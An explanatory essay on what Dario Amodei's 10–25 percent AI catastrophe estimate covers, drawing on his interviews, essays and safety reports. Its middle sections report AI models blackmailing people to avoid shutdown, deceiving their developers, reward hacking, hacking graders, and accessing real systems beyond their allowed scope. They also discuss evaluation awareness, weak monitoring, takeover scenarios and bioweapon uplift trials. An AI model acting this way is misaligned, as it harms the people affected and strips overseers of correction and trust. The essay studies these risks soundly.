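# Which catastrophes Dario Amodei counts in his 10–25 percent AI risk figure

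## The figure and the causes he named when he gave it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, has several times since 2023 estimated the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. He gave a range of 10 to 25 percent in October 2023 and a figure of 25 percent in September 2025. The estimate covers more than one kind of disaster, but he has never published a breakdown, so working out what it includes has to start with what he said when he gave it.

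People who work on AI use the slang term p(doom), short for "probability of doom", for estimates like this. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a 2026 Axios explainer, defines it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It adds that some people use "doom" to mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity losing control over its own society. Estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, says 10 to 20 percent, but also says that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

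*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology and programming. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and do it better than the most capable humans. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought at the time that such a system might be one or two years away, or considerably more. He calls this the level of AI that raises civilizational concerns for him, so his figure is presumably about a world with powerful AI, although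 the quoted sentences that give the figure don't state that condition.

### Four occasions

On 10 July 2023, at Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference in Deer Valley, Utah, Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei about the existential risks of AI and whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. According to *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023), Amodei guessed that things would go really well, then added that "there's a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". "This" is presumably AI development as a whole. "Go wrong" doesn't specify how bad the outcome has to be, so on the wording alone it would include a future of mass surveillance and mass unemployment in which nobody dies.

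Three months later, on 6 October 2023, the software investor Logan Bartlett released a long podcast interview in which Amodei gave odds of 10 to 25 percent that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The phrase "on the scale of human civilization" sets a lower limit on the harm, which excludes smaller harms that the July wording would have included. Because "something" leaves the cause open, the sentence fits a rogue machine, a terrorist or a war equally well. Within two weeks, the text accompanying Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)*, a podcast episode about worst-case scenarios, quoted the range and the threshold but no causes.

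The chapter list for The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023) places his answer in a chapter on the probability of AI catastrophe, which starts at 1:38:03. The next chapter, on the misuse of AI, starts at 1:40:52 and runs for nearly four minutes. This order is what one would expect if the figure includes misuse, but it is weak evidence, since a host can change the subject at any time and the chapter titles are the show's, not Amodei's. A separate chapter on whether AI will destroy humanity comes almost forty minutes earlier and lasts only 35 seconds, so whoever divided up the episode treated that question as distinct from the one about catastrophe.

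Amodei gave the 25 percent figure on 17 September 2025, at a summit that the news outlet Axios held in Washington. Jim VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, asked him for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei answered, according to Axios's *Amodei on AI*, and then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". Exactly what he was answering is a little unclear, because Axios describes the question in two ways and he repeated neither. The article explains p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. In Axios's social media post about the exchange, which Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* reproduces, VandeHei asks for the probability that AI "ends in disaster".

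The two 2025 numbers also add up to 100 percent. Taken literally, that leaves no room for a future that is merely disappointing, or good for some countries and awful for others. Either he was speaking roughly, which seems likely since he was on a stage discussing a term he had just said he hated, or "really, really badly" covers everything short of a very good outcome. If so, the 25 percent from 2025 includes milder outcomes than the 10 to 25 percent from 2023, and the two figures measure slightly different things. The 2023 wording avoids this problem because the remaining 75 to 90 percent could include mediocre outcomes.

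The figure came up again in Emily Chang's documentary about Anthropic, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), which Bloomberg released on 10 June 2026 in its series The Circuit. Near the end, according to the transcript, *Inside Anthropic* (2026), Chang told Amodei that he had given a chance of roughly 10 to 25 percent of "civilizational collapse" and asked whether something Anthropic built could cause it. He said he certainly hoped not and explained where "that probability" comes from, without disputing the range or her name for the event. He compared Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its rivals but still cannot guarantee that its planes will never crash. When Chang replied that nobody would board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing, he agreed that "25% is too high."

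In context, that last remark is a judgment about which risks people should accept, though it could easily be mistaken for a revised estimate. He was agreeing with Chang about the plane, and he went on to say that the goal is to make the probability much lower. According to the summary published with *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the extended cut that followed a week later, he "reaffirmed" the range and argued that Anthropic lowers the probability more than it raises it. "Reaffirmed" is a bit strong for the exchange in the documentary, where Chang brought up both the number and the noun; "accepted" would be closer. Amodei did not repeat the flat 25 percent there as a new estimate of his own.

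It seems doubtful that Amodei's estimate rose from 10 or 20 percent to 25, though the order of his statements could suggest it. Twenty-five was already the top of the 2023 range, and Axios noted in 2025 that he had been on record with 25 percent before. Nine months after the summit he let the older range stand, and in the extended interview he called himself "increasingly optimistic" about getting through. He may have one rough estimate that he rounds differently on different days, which would explain all of this at least as well as a change of mind. None of the quoted statements includes a date by which the catastrophe would have to happen.

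### Why the figure is not an estimate of extinction

The October 2023 wording is the most exact of the four, and its threshold is a disaster on the scale of human civilization. Extinction clearly meets it, and so do some events that leave most people alive. An engineered plague that killed a large part of humanity and brought down most governments would surely count, even with billions of survivors. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would plausibly count too, even if it killed no one.

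Because every extinction is also a civilization-scale catastrophe, the probability of extinction can't be higher than the figure:

P(extinction) ≤ P(civilization-scale catastrophe)

The 10–25 percent figure sets an upper limit on Amodei's estimate of the chance of extinction, but no lower limit. Someone who put the total risk at 25 percent could consistently put the risk of extinction at 24 percent or at 1 percent.

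Amodei distinguishes between sizes of disaster in his writing. In a June 2026 essay, he recalled what Anthropic had expected of AI in 2023 and 2024: biological weapons that could threaten millions of people, and autonomous misbehaviour that "in extreme cases could even threaten humanity itself". Only the second is an extinction risk as he describes it. It is hard to say whether the first is on the scale of civilization, because he gave no death toll for that threshold. Civilization, in most senses of the word, survived the Second World War, which killed tens of millions of people, so a weapon that killed five million might fall outside his figure. One that killed a billion would presumably be included.

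Much of the press coverage misses this distinction. Newcomer put the 2023 quotation, which refers to civilization, under a title about AI killing everyone, though the text notes that Amodei himself considers a duller future most likely. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* uses "society-ending disaster" for the 2025 number, a phrase closer to the 2023 threshold than "destroys humanity" is. It also explains what Amodei meant by "really, really badly", mentioning existential risks, badly misused AI and runaway outcomes. That explanation may well be right, but it is the journalist's own and so is not evidence of what Amodei counts.

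Amodei's figure is hard to compare with other people's. Axios' 2026 article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* puts his 25 percent next to two estimates of human extinction specifically. Hinton puts the odds at 10 to 20 percent, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts them above 10 percent within the next decade. These numbers don't show that Amodei is more pessimistic than Hubinger, because Hubinger's estimate covers a narrower event and has a deadline. Hubinger's probability for the wider event, with no deadline, must be at least as high and could be much higher. The two men might agree, or Hubinger might be much more pessimistic.

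Windows Central made the opposite mistake and understated the catastrophe. In its headline, Amodei warns of a 25 percent chance that AI "could threaten job losses and security risks". But in May 2025 he had predicted that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years, with unemployment of 10 to 20 percent, and at the summit he discussed taxing AI companies to help pay for the transition. These remarks suggest that he more or less expects heavy job losses, so 25 percent would be a strangely low figure for him if such losses alone counted as "really, really badly". At most, the figure includes some much worse version of them.

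### Which causes he put beside the number

At the Fortune conference in July 2023, Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when they would arrive. The short-term risks, "things like bias and misinformation", were already present. In the medium term, a couple of years away, he expected models to get better at science, engineering and biology, and people to use them to do very bad things they could not have done before. The long-term risks come with agency, when models act in the world through a robot or over the internet instead of only producing text. He said we then have to worry about systems "becoming too autonomous" and being hard to stop or control. He described existential risk as "the extreme end" of that worry, but advised the audience not to "freak out about" it because it lies at the end of an exponential and won't happen tomorrow.

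Amodei did not say that the 10 or 20 percent was the sum of the three tiers. He gave the tiers in answer to Kahn's question about existential risk, and the number in answer to the question about optimism. If he meant the number to cover only existential risk, it belongs entirely to AI that escapes control, the only tier for which he used the word "existential". If he meant "go wrong" as broadly as it sounds, the number also covers misuse. The October wording favours the broader reading, since a disaster can be civilization-sized without being existential, and misuse of biology is an obvious way to cause one. Neither reading seems to include bias and misinformation, at least in the form they had in 2023.

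In June 2026 he gave Chang a different sort of list. He said the probability comes from a "very straightforward recipe", whose ingredients are the technology, the existence of many countries, and the existence of many companies within an economy, with new ones springing up wherever there is a gap. These are conditions that make disasters hard to prevent, because no single company or country can remove the danger by behaving well or by stopping. In the airline comparison, one careful carrier lowers its own share of the crashes, but the other carriers keep flying. He was explaining why the chance of something happening stays as high as it does, whereas in 2023 he had described things that could happen. The two answers are compatible, though they overlap less than one might expect.

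| Possible cause | July 2023, with "10% or 20%" | June 2026, with "10 to 25%" |
|---|---|---|
| AI that people cannot stop or control | Yes, as the long-term risk | Only by implication, in "the technology" |
| People using AI to do great harm | Yes, as the medium-term risk | No |
| Biological weapons | Only by implication, in the mention of biology | No |
| Many countries and companies building AI at once | No | Yes |
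| Authoritarian rule | No | Only by implication, if at all, in "many countries" |
| Job loss | No | No |
| Bias and misinformation | Yes, as the short-term risk | No |

Amodei at best implied biological weapons and authoritarian rule, the two causes that a reader of his later writing would most expect. He implied biological weapons fairly strongly when he said that models will get better at biology and that people will then do very bad things with them, since a former biologist could have few other things in mind. The evidence that he meant authoritarian rule is much weaker. By "many countries" he might have meant that one of them could use AI to dominate the rest, that they could blunder into a war over it, or only that no single government can call a halt. Earlier in the same documentary he talked about a "resurgent authoritarian" bloc, with Russia in Ukraine and China threatening Taiwan,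 but he was then defending Anthropic's work for the American military, and the figure had not yet come up.

Axios's article on the September 2025 figure gives the number and both halves of the split but doesn't list causes. In Windows Central's account of the interview, Amodei discussed white-collar unemployment and Claude writing most of the code for its own successor. The account also describes newer models that cheat on tests by writing programs to fool the evaluators. VandeHei asked whether the company feared creating a monster, and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who runs its policy work, replied that they worry about it a lot and study the insides of models for that reason. These topics came up in the same interview, but that doesn't make them components of the 25 percent. The link between the number and jobs and security came from the headline.

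Amodei includes job loss with the other two causes when he lists what Anthropic works on. He told CBS News, "We're thinking about the economic impacts of AI," and then named misuse and "losing control of the model". Since his July 2023 answer, he had dropped bias and misinformation and added the economy. The list shows that economic harm is among his main concerns, but he gave no probability with it, so it is unclear whether he counts any economic harm as a civilization-scale catastrophe.

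His fullest list is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay he published on Monday 26 January 2026. Axios had the essay in advance, and its *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the danger as "civilization-level damage", which is very near the 2023 threshold. Amodei asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears around 2027, and that a national security adviser has to say what is worrying about it. He gives five answers. "Autonomy risks" are that the country might have hostile intentions of its own and might be able to dominate the world. "Misuse for destruction" covers what terrorists could get the geniuses to do if they follow instructions. "Misuse for seizing power" is the danger that a dictator or a rogue company builds and controls the country from the start. "Economic disruption" is mass unemployment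 or an extreme concentration of wealth caused by the country's peaceful participation in the world economy, even if none of the first three dangers is present. "Indirect effects" are whatever else goes wrong because everything changes so fast. Amodei also warns that nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and that there may be risks he hasn't thought of, so he is not offering the five categories as a breakdown of the 25 percent.

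## Misaligned AI acting on its own

The first danger on that list, "autonomy risks", comes from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend and would reject. Amodei first considers what such a system could do if it tried. His country of geniuses could divide its efforts among software, cyber operations, research on physical technologies, relationship building and statecraft, and he thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". He argues that even without a body, it could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, or speed up robotics research and build its own fleet of robots. It could also manipulate or pay people to act for it. He therefore takes the ability more or less for granted and focuses on the uncertainty about whether an AI would ever choose to use it.

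Amodei thinks AI might become misaligned and act on its own because nobody fully controls what training produces. Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, and he compares the process to growing something instead of building it. AI companies' models have already shown obsessions, sycophancy, laziness, deception, blackmail and scheming, and some have cheated by hacking the software they run in.

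Most such behaviour is only a nuisance, but a few exceptions are enough for Amodei's argument. Some fraction of the strange behaviours will be coherent, focused and persistent, and he expects coherence to increase as models take on longer tasks. Some fraction will also be destructive, first to individuals and then, as models become more capable, perhaps to humanity as a whole. A catastrophe requires behaviour that is both persistent and destructive, in a system capable enough to carry it out. Amodei doesn't estimate either fraction or their overlap. He says we don't need a specific story of how it happens, because "the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability" is plausible and dangerous enough.

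Amodei describes several ways a model could become dangerous. Its training text includes many science-fiction stories in which AIs rebel, and these could shape how it expects itself to behave. It could take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that exterminating humanity is justified because humans eat animals. It could conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by eliminating all the other players. It could also come out of training with a personality that we would call psychotic, paranoid or violent in a person, and act accordingly. Even a desire for power might be a character trait picked up from fiction, like that of a villain who enjoys being a mastermind more than achieving his goals.

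Amodei mentions the extermination of humanity in three of these four scenarios, so autonomy risk adds to his probability of extinction. Autonomy risk also covers a takeover that leaves people alive, since he talks about an AI country "imposing its will on everyone else".

### Why other AIs and testing may not stop it

Amodei doubts that well-behaved AIs would keep the bad ones in check the way people do with each other, partly because AI systems vary much less than people. Companies across the industry use similar training and alignment methods, and all their systems may derive from a handful of base models, so the methods could fail everywhere at once.

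The chance that every powerful AI is misaligned depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies each build a powerful AI, and each AI has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten are misaligned is one in ten billion, so there will almost certainly be aligned systems to counter any misaligned ones. If all ten companies rely on the same flawed method, so that their systems either all fail or all work, the chance is one in ten.

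Amodei also points out that some technologies favour the attacker, so a few misaligned AIs could do terrible damage even with many good ones defending. In that case, independence between systems raises the risk. If each of ten systems has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 65 percent when they are independent, but only 10 percent when they all fail together. A shared flaw is therefore the main danger if good AIs can contain bad ones, while the number of systems is the main danger if they can't. Either is enough to make a balance of power unreliable, and Amodei adds that it hasn't always worked among humans.

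Testing before release has a different weakness, because a model may recognize that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so during some of Anthropic's pre-release alignment evaluations. When Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, directly altered a test model's beliefs so that it thought nobody was evaluating it, the model became more misaligned, though Amodei doesn't say by how much. A good test result could therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it noticed the test. Amodei thinks hidden problems are especially likely to emerge when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it can then do many more things, including deceive people about what it has done.

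### Neither impossible nor inevitable

Amodei sets out his own view by rejecting two others. The first is that AI can't turn on us. He thinks the odd behaviour that companies have already seen in their models refutes it. People who hold this view argue that companies train models to do what humans ask, so a model has nowhere to get an impulse to kill people, just as a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't. Amodei understands this to be the view of Yann LeCun, whose low estimate of doom came up earlier.

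The opposite view is that training will inevitably produce an AI that seeks power. The argument for this is at least 20 years old, and Amodei gives it in some detail:

1. Developers train a model to achieve many different goals in many different environments, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug.
2. Gaining power helps with nearly all of these goals.
3. The model generalizes the lesson, either by coming to seek power for its own sake or by reasoning its way to power as a means to each new task.
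4. It treats the real world as one more task and seeks power there, at humanity's expense.

The second step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as getting resources and not being switched off.

Amodei objects that people mistake this vague argument about incentives for "definitive proof". It involves predicting how a model will generalize from millions of environments, and he says such predictions have repeatedly been wrong. He thinks the argument assumes a model that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that a model picks up a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from the text it first learns from. Later training seems mostly to select among them. It can also teach the model how to work, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from its goals alone.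 These findings make Amodei less worried about the classic power-seeking story but more worried about behaviour that nobody has thought of.

Amodei concludes that misalignment is not "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but considers it "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". "From first principles" could mean that he thinks misalignment is improbable, or only that nobody can show it to be probable by pure reasoning. Later in the essay he rejects the claim that something will go wrong "by default", which suggests he thinks misalignment is less likely than not. He presumably uses "measurable" loosely to mean "not negligible", since nobody has measured the probability.

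This tells us less about the figure than one might expect. The probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is a product:

P(autonomy catastrophe) = P(misalignment) × P(catastrophe, given misalignment)

His statement is about the first factor. Suppose he thinks there is a 40 percent chance of serious misalignment in powerful AI, which would still be "not probable". If one such case in ten ended in catastrophe, autonomy risk would make up 4 percentage points of his figure. If half of them did, it would make up 20 points, which is most of the 25. These numbers are only examples, as he has given neither factor. His words rule out a share of zero, but they don't lower the upper limit, which is the whole figure.

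In the sentence about first principles, he puts "and thus existential risk from AI" in brackets after "misalignment", as if one led directly to the other. At the Fortune conference in 2023, he also used the word "existential" only for AI that escapes control. This is some evidence that he thinks of autonomy risk first when discussing human survival, but it doesn't show how large he thinks the risk is.

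### The laboratory evidence

The case for a "measurable" probability depends largely on experiments, and Amodei describes three in which Anthropic's models misbehaved. In one, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived and undermined Anthropic employees who gave it instructions, because it believed it should work against evil people.

In the second experiment, researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Anthropic also tested leading models from all the other major developers, and they often did the same, so a quirk of Anthropic's training is unlikely to be the cause. The shared behavior is a small example of the correlated failure among rival AIs that worries Amodei.

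The third experiment is about "reward hacking", which means cheating to get the reward for a task. Researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei's explanation is that Claude decided it must be a "bad person" and took on the rest of that personality. Anthropic solved the problem by instead telling Claude to reward hack whenever it could, and explaining that this would help the researchers understand their training environments.

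This success is better evidence for Amodei's explanation than the original misbehaviour was. If Claude had merely learned that cheating is rewarded, it would presumably have generalized in the same way with or without permission to cheat. Instead, the broader bad behaviour depended on what cheating implied about the kind of character Claude was playing. This fits the theory of personas better than the theory of a single-minded pursuer of goals.

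The blackmail is harder to interpret. Instrumental convergence predicts this sort of behaviour, because shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal. But a model trained on a lot of fiction about threatened machines might do the same thing because it is reproducing the usual plot. Amodei doesn't say which explanation he prefers, and his short account fits both.

Critics have objected that such experiments entrap the model, because researchers set up a situation in which bad behaviour is the logical next step and then act surprised when it happens. Amodei replies that real training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognize only afterwards. For example, developers may tell a model to obey humans and never to do certain bad things, and the model may then observe that many humans do those things. He also notes that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real production training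 environments. This is a good answer to the claim that the traps are artificial, but it doesn't help much in estimating how common they are or how often they would lead to something terrible. The figure depends on both, and for the blackmail he gives no frequencies beyond "sometimes" and "often".

### What 2026 added

In January 2026, Amodei thought Anthropic could realistically aim that year for a Claude that "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution", the document of values and principles Anthropic uses to train it. He was optimistic that better training, interpretability, monitoring and legislation could together deal with autonomy risk. He worried most about the legislation and the least responsible companies.

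By September he sounded more alarmed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities, gives two reasons for the change. One is that AI has become much better at helping to build its successors. The other is a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without being asked to, a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to break into the software that graded their performance. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

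Amodei argues that a group with the same degree of misalignment and greater capabilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be an enormous disaster, but the loss would be well under 1 percent of annual world output and by itself would probably not reach the threshold of "the scale of human civilization". He adds that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails, so the botnet is better understood as a step toward the kind of event he counts.

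He also warned against treating the incident as one company's failure, and Anthropic has had milder incidents of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. That doesn't excuse Claude's behaviour in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. All these models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. The incidents show that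 the first part of Amodei's argument, about unpredictable behaviour, also holds outside staged experiments. Nobody can use them to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because none of these models was powerful enough to cause one.

Anthropic rated the risk from its models as low at the time. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's previous rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings was "very low". In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment across all situations. If they did, it thinks catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely" to be prevented. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, a concern Amodei has raised about testing.

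METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

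The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Anthropic has since begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on much more non-public data. It covers the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

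A low risk rating for the models of July 2026 is compatible with a figure of 25 percent, because the figure is presumably about powerful AI, not those models. METR agreed with the low rating mainly because the models had limited capabilities, a reason that will stop applying as models approach Amodei's definition of powerful AI. A low rating would then have to rest on alignment training and safeguards, which METR found less convincing.

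### The objection that he underrates the danger

Some critics think Amodei is still far too relaxed. In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, host Liron Shapira went through the January essay with Harlan Stewart, who works in communications for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Stewart gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone, or 75 if he had to pick one number, and Shapira said about 50. Stewart put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if someone built such an AI with current methods, and most of his optimism comes from the possibility that nobody will do so.

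Their first complaint is that "inevitable" is a straw man. Stewart said that if he thought doom was inevitable he would relax, since nothing he did would matter. For him, the question is whether the risk is high enough to justify a pause. MIRI's published position supports him. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) calls human extinction the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but also says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it.

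This complaint is about half right. Amodei defines "doomerism" partly as the belief that doom is inevitable, and MIRI doesn't believe that. But the view he attacks in his discussion of misalignment is narrower: that the training of powerful AI inevitably leads to power-seeking. Stewart's "over ninety percent" is close to that, and it conflicts with Amodei's statement that misalignment isn't even probable from first principles. So the two disagree even without the word "inevitable", and Amodei would have made this clearer by arguing against "very likely" instead.

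Shapira and Stewart also object to Amodei's dismissal of theory. Any prediction about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet needs some theory to connect it with what people have observed, and Stewart found it strange to fault an argument for not being a proof. This seems fair, since an argument can justify a high probability without proving its conclusion. Stewart added that Amodei wants stronger evidence before supporting drastic action but never says what would count. That was a reasonable criticism in January, when Amodei called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". By September he was asking for a slowdown and had named the evidence that persuaded him, although he still did not propose to halt training.

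The deepest disagreement is about whether a model's character is what matters. Shapira compares an AI to a car. Its personality is the driver, and its ability to work out which actions will bring about a given result is the "goal engine". Any AI that can do what Amodei predicts must have a very powerful engine. Shapira argues that which plan is most likely to work is a fact about the world, so a friendly AI will know about the ruthless plans too. He thinks changing a few lines of code would be enough to replace the driver. He also worries that a friendly AI could write a successor that has its abilities but not its personality. In his view, having several goals doesn't help either, because "a bit of A and a bit of B" is still a goal that an AI can pursue ruthlessly.

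Amodei's best reply is that knowing about a ruthless plan is different from choosing it. Many people know how to get ahead by cheating but don't, and the reward-hacking experiment suggests that a model's idea of its own character can strongly affect its behaviour. The July incident fits Shapira's account better, because agents that attack unrelated targets and go after the grader look a lot like a goal engine with a poor driver. On this evidence, character probably matters a good deal in current models, but it is much less clear that it would survive heavy training for results in more capable ones.

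Part of what Shapira fears also falls outside autonomy risk as Amodei defines it. It is misuse if a person removes the friendly personality and sets the goal engine to work on something terrible, but an autonomy risk if the AI creates the ruthless successor by itself. Two people could therefore agree about the goal engine and still assign quite different shares of the figure to misaligned AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei, in his later writing, asserts that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. Mowshowitz had already written in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic looks good if the problems are hard but its methods can solve them, and that things look grim for everyone if they can't. Not everyone at Anthropic is confident that they can.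 Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of extinction is above 10 percent, wrote in a post reproduced in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Near the end of the episode, Shapira guessed that Amodei's p(doom) was below 2 percent, though he admitted he was putting words in Amodei's mouth. Amodei had said 25 percent four months before he published the essay. Shapira's guess could still be right about extinction caused by misaligned AI, which is only part of what the 25 percent covers.

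## Bioweapons and other mass destruction by small groups

Amodei uses the term "misuse for destruction" for the danger that someone could cause a catastrophe with an AI that does exactly what they ask. To separate this danger from misalignment, he supposes that developers have solved the autonomy problem and that anyone in the world can rent one of the geniuses in the datacenter. He includes chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, but he is by far most worried about biological attacks because they could do so much damage and are so hard to defend against.

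### Motive and ability

Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability. Amodei takes this idea from an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned about 25 years ago that new technologies would let individuals cause mass destruction without large facilities or rare raw materials. Amodei adds that people with the motive may be less likely to have the ability. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a PhD in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and such people seldom want to kill thousands of strangers.

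There are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher, seems to have orchestrated the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this was because they couldn't. Seiichi Endo, an Aum member with training in virology, tried to produce biological weapons and failed.

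Many terrorists are fairly well educated, but Amodei argues that selection would produce this pattern even if skill and the desire to attack were negatively correlated. If an attack takes a lot of skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, however rare skill is among those who want to try.

AI could give people who already want to cause mass destruction the ability to do it. Amodei worries less about a model reciting facts than about one that acts like tech support, guiding an average person through a long process over weeks or months and helping whenever something goes wrong. With that help, the "disturbed loner" would be as capable as a virologist. Experts might also be able to do more damage than before.

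Nobody knows the numbers that would settle how dangerous this is, but a made-up example shows how the argument works:

capable attackers = people with the motive × share of them with the ability

Suppose 1,000 people in the world want to start a plague badly enough to work on it for months. If one in 10,000 of them has the ability, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.1, so there are probably none. If AI raises that share to one in 100, the expected number rises to 10. If AI only triples the original share, the expected number rises to 0.3. The size of the risk therefore depends on how much AI helps, which Anthropic has spent several years trying to estimate.

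### From the Senate warning to stricter safeguards

Amodei testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, less than three months before he gave the range of 10 to 25 percent. According to his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether language models could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably", and he called this the first signs of risk. He extrapolated two to three years ahead and saw a "substantial risk" that AI could fill in all the missing pieces without appropriate guardrails. In spoken remarks quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, he called this a grave threat to US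 national security.

His forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026. It was about what AI would make technically possible without guardrails, so the absence of an attack in that period doesn't refute it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, the stricter set of protections in its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that these protections make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and make its weights, the numbers that constitute the trained model, harder to steal. Anthropic's threshold for requiring them was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. The company applied the protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule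 out that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had done so.

By January 2026 Amodei was making a stronger claim, writing that as of mid-2025 models might already be helping substantially in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He also thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree, but not a biology degree, through the whole process of producing a bioweapon.

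### How much AI helps

Researchers call this kind of help "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25 percent for the group without Claude, 42 percent for the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 percent for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4.

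Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but close enough that the company did not want to rule out the danger.

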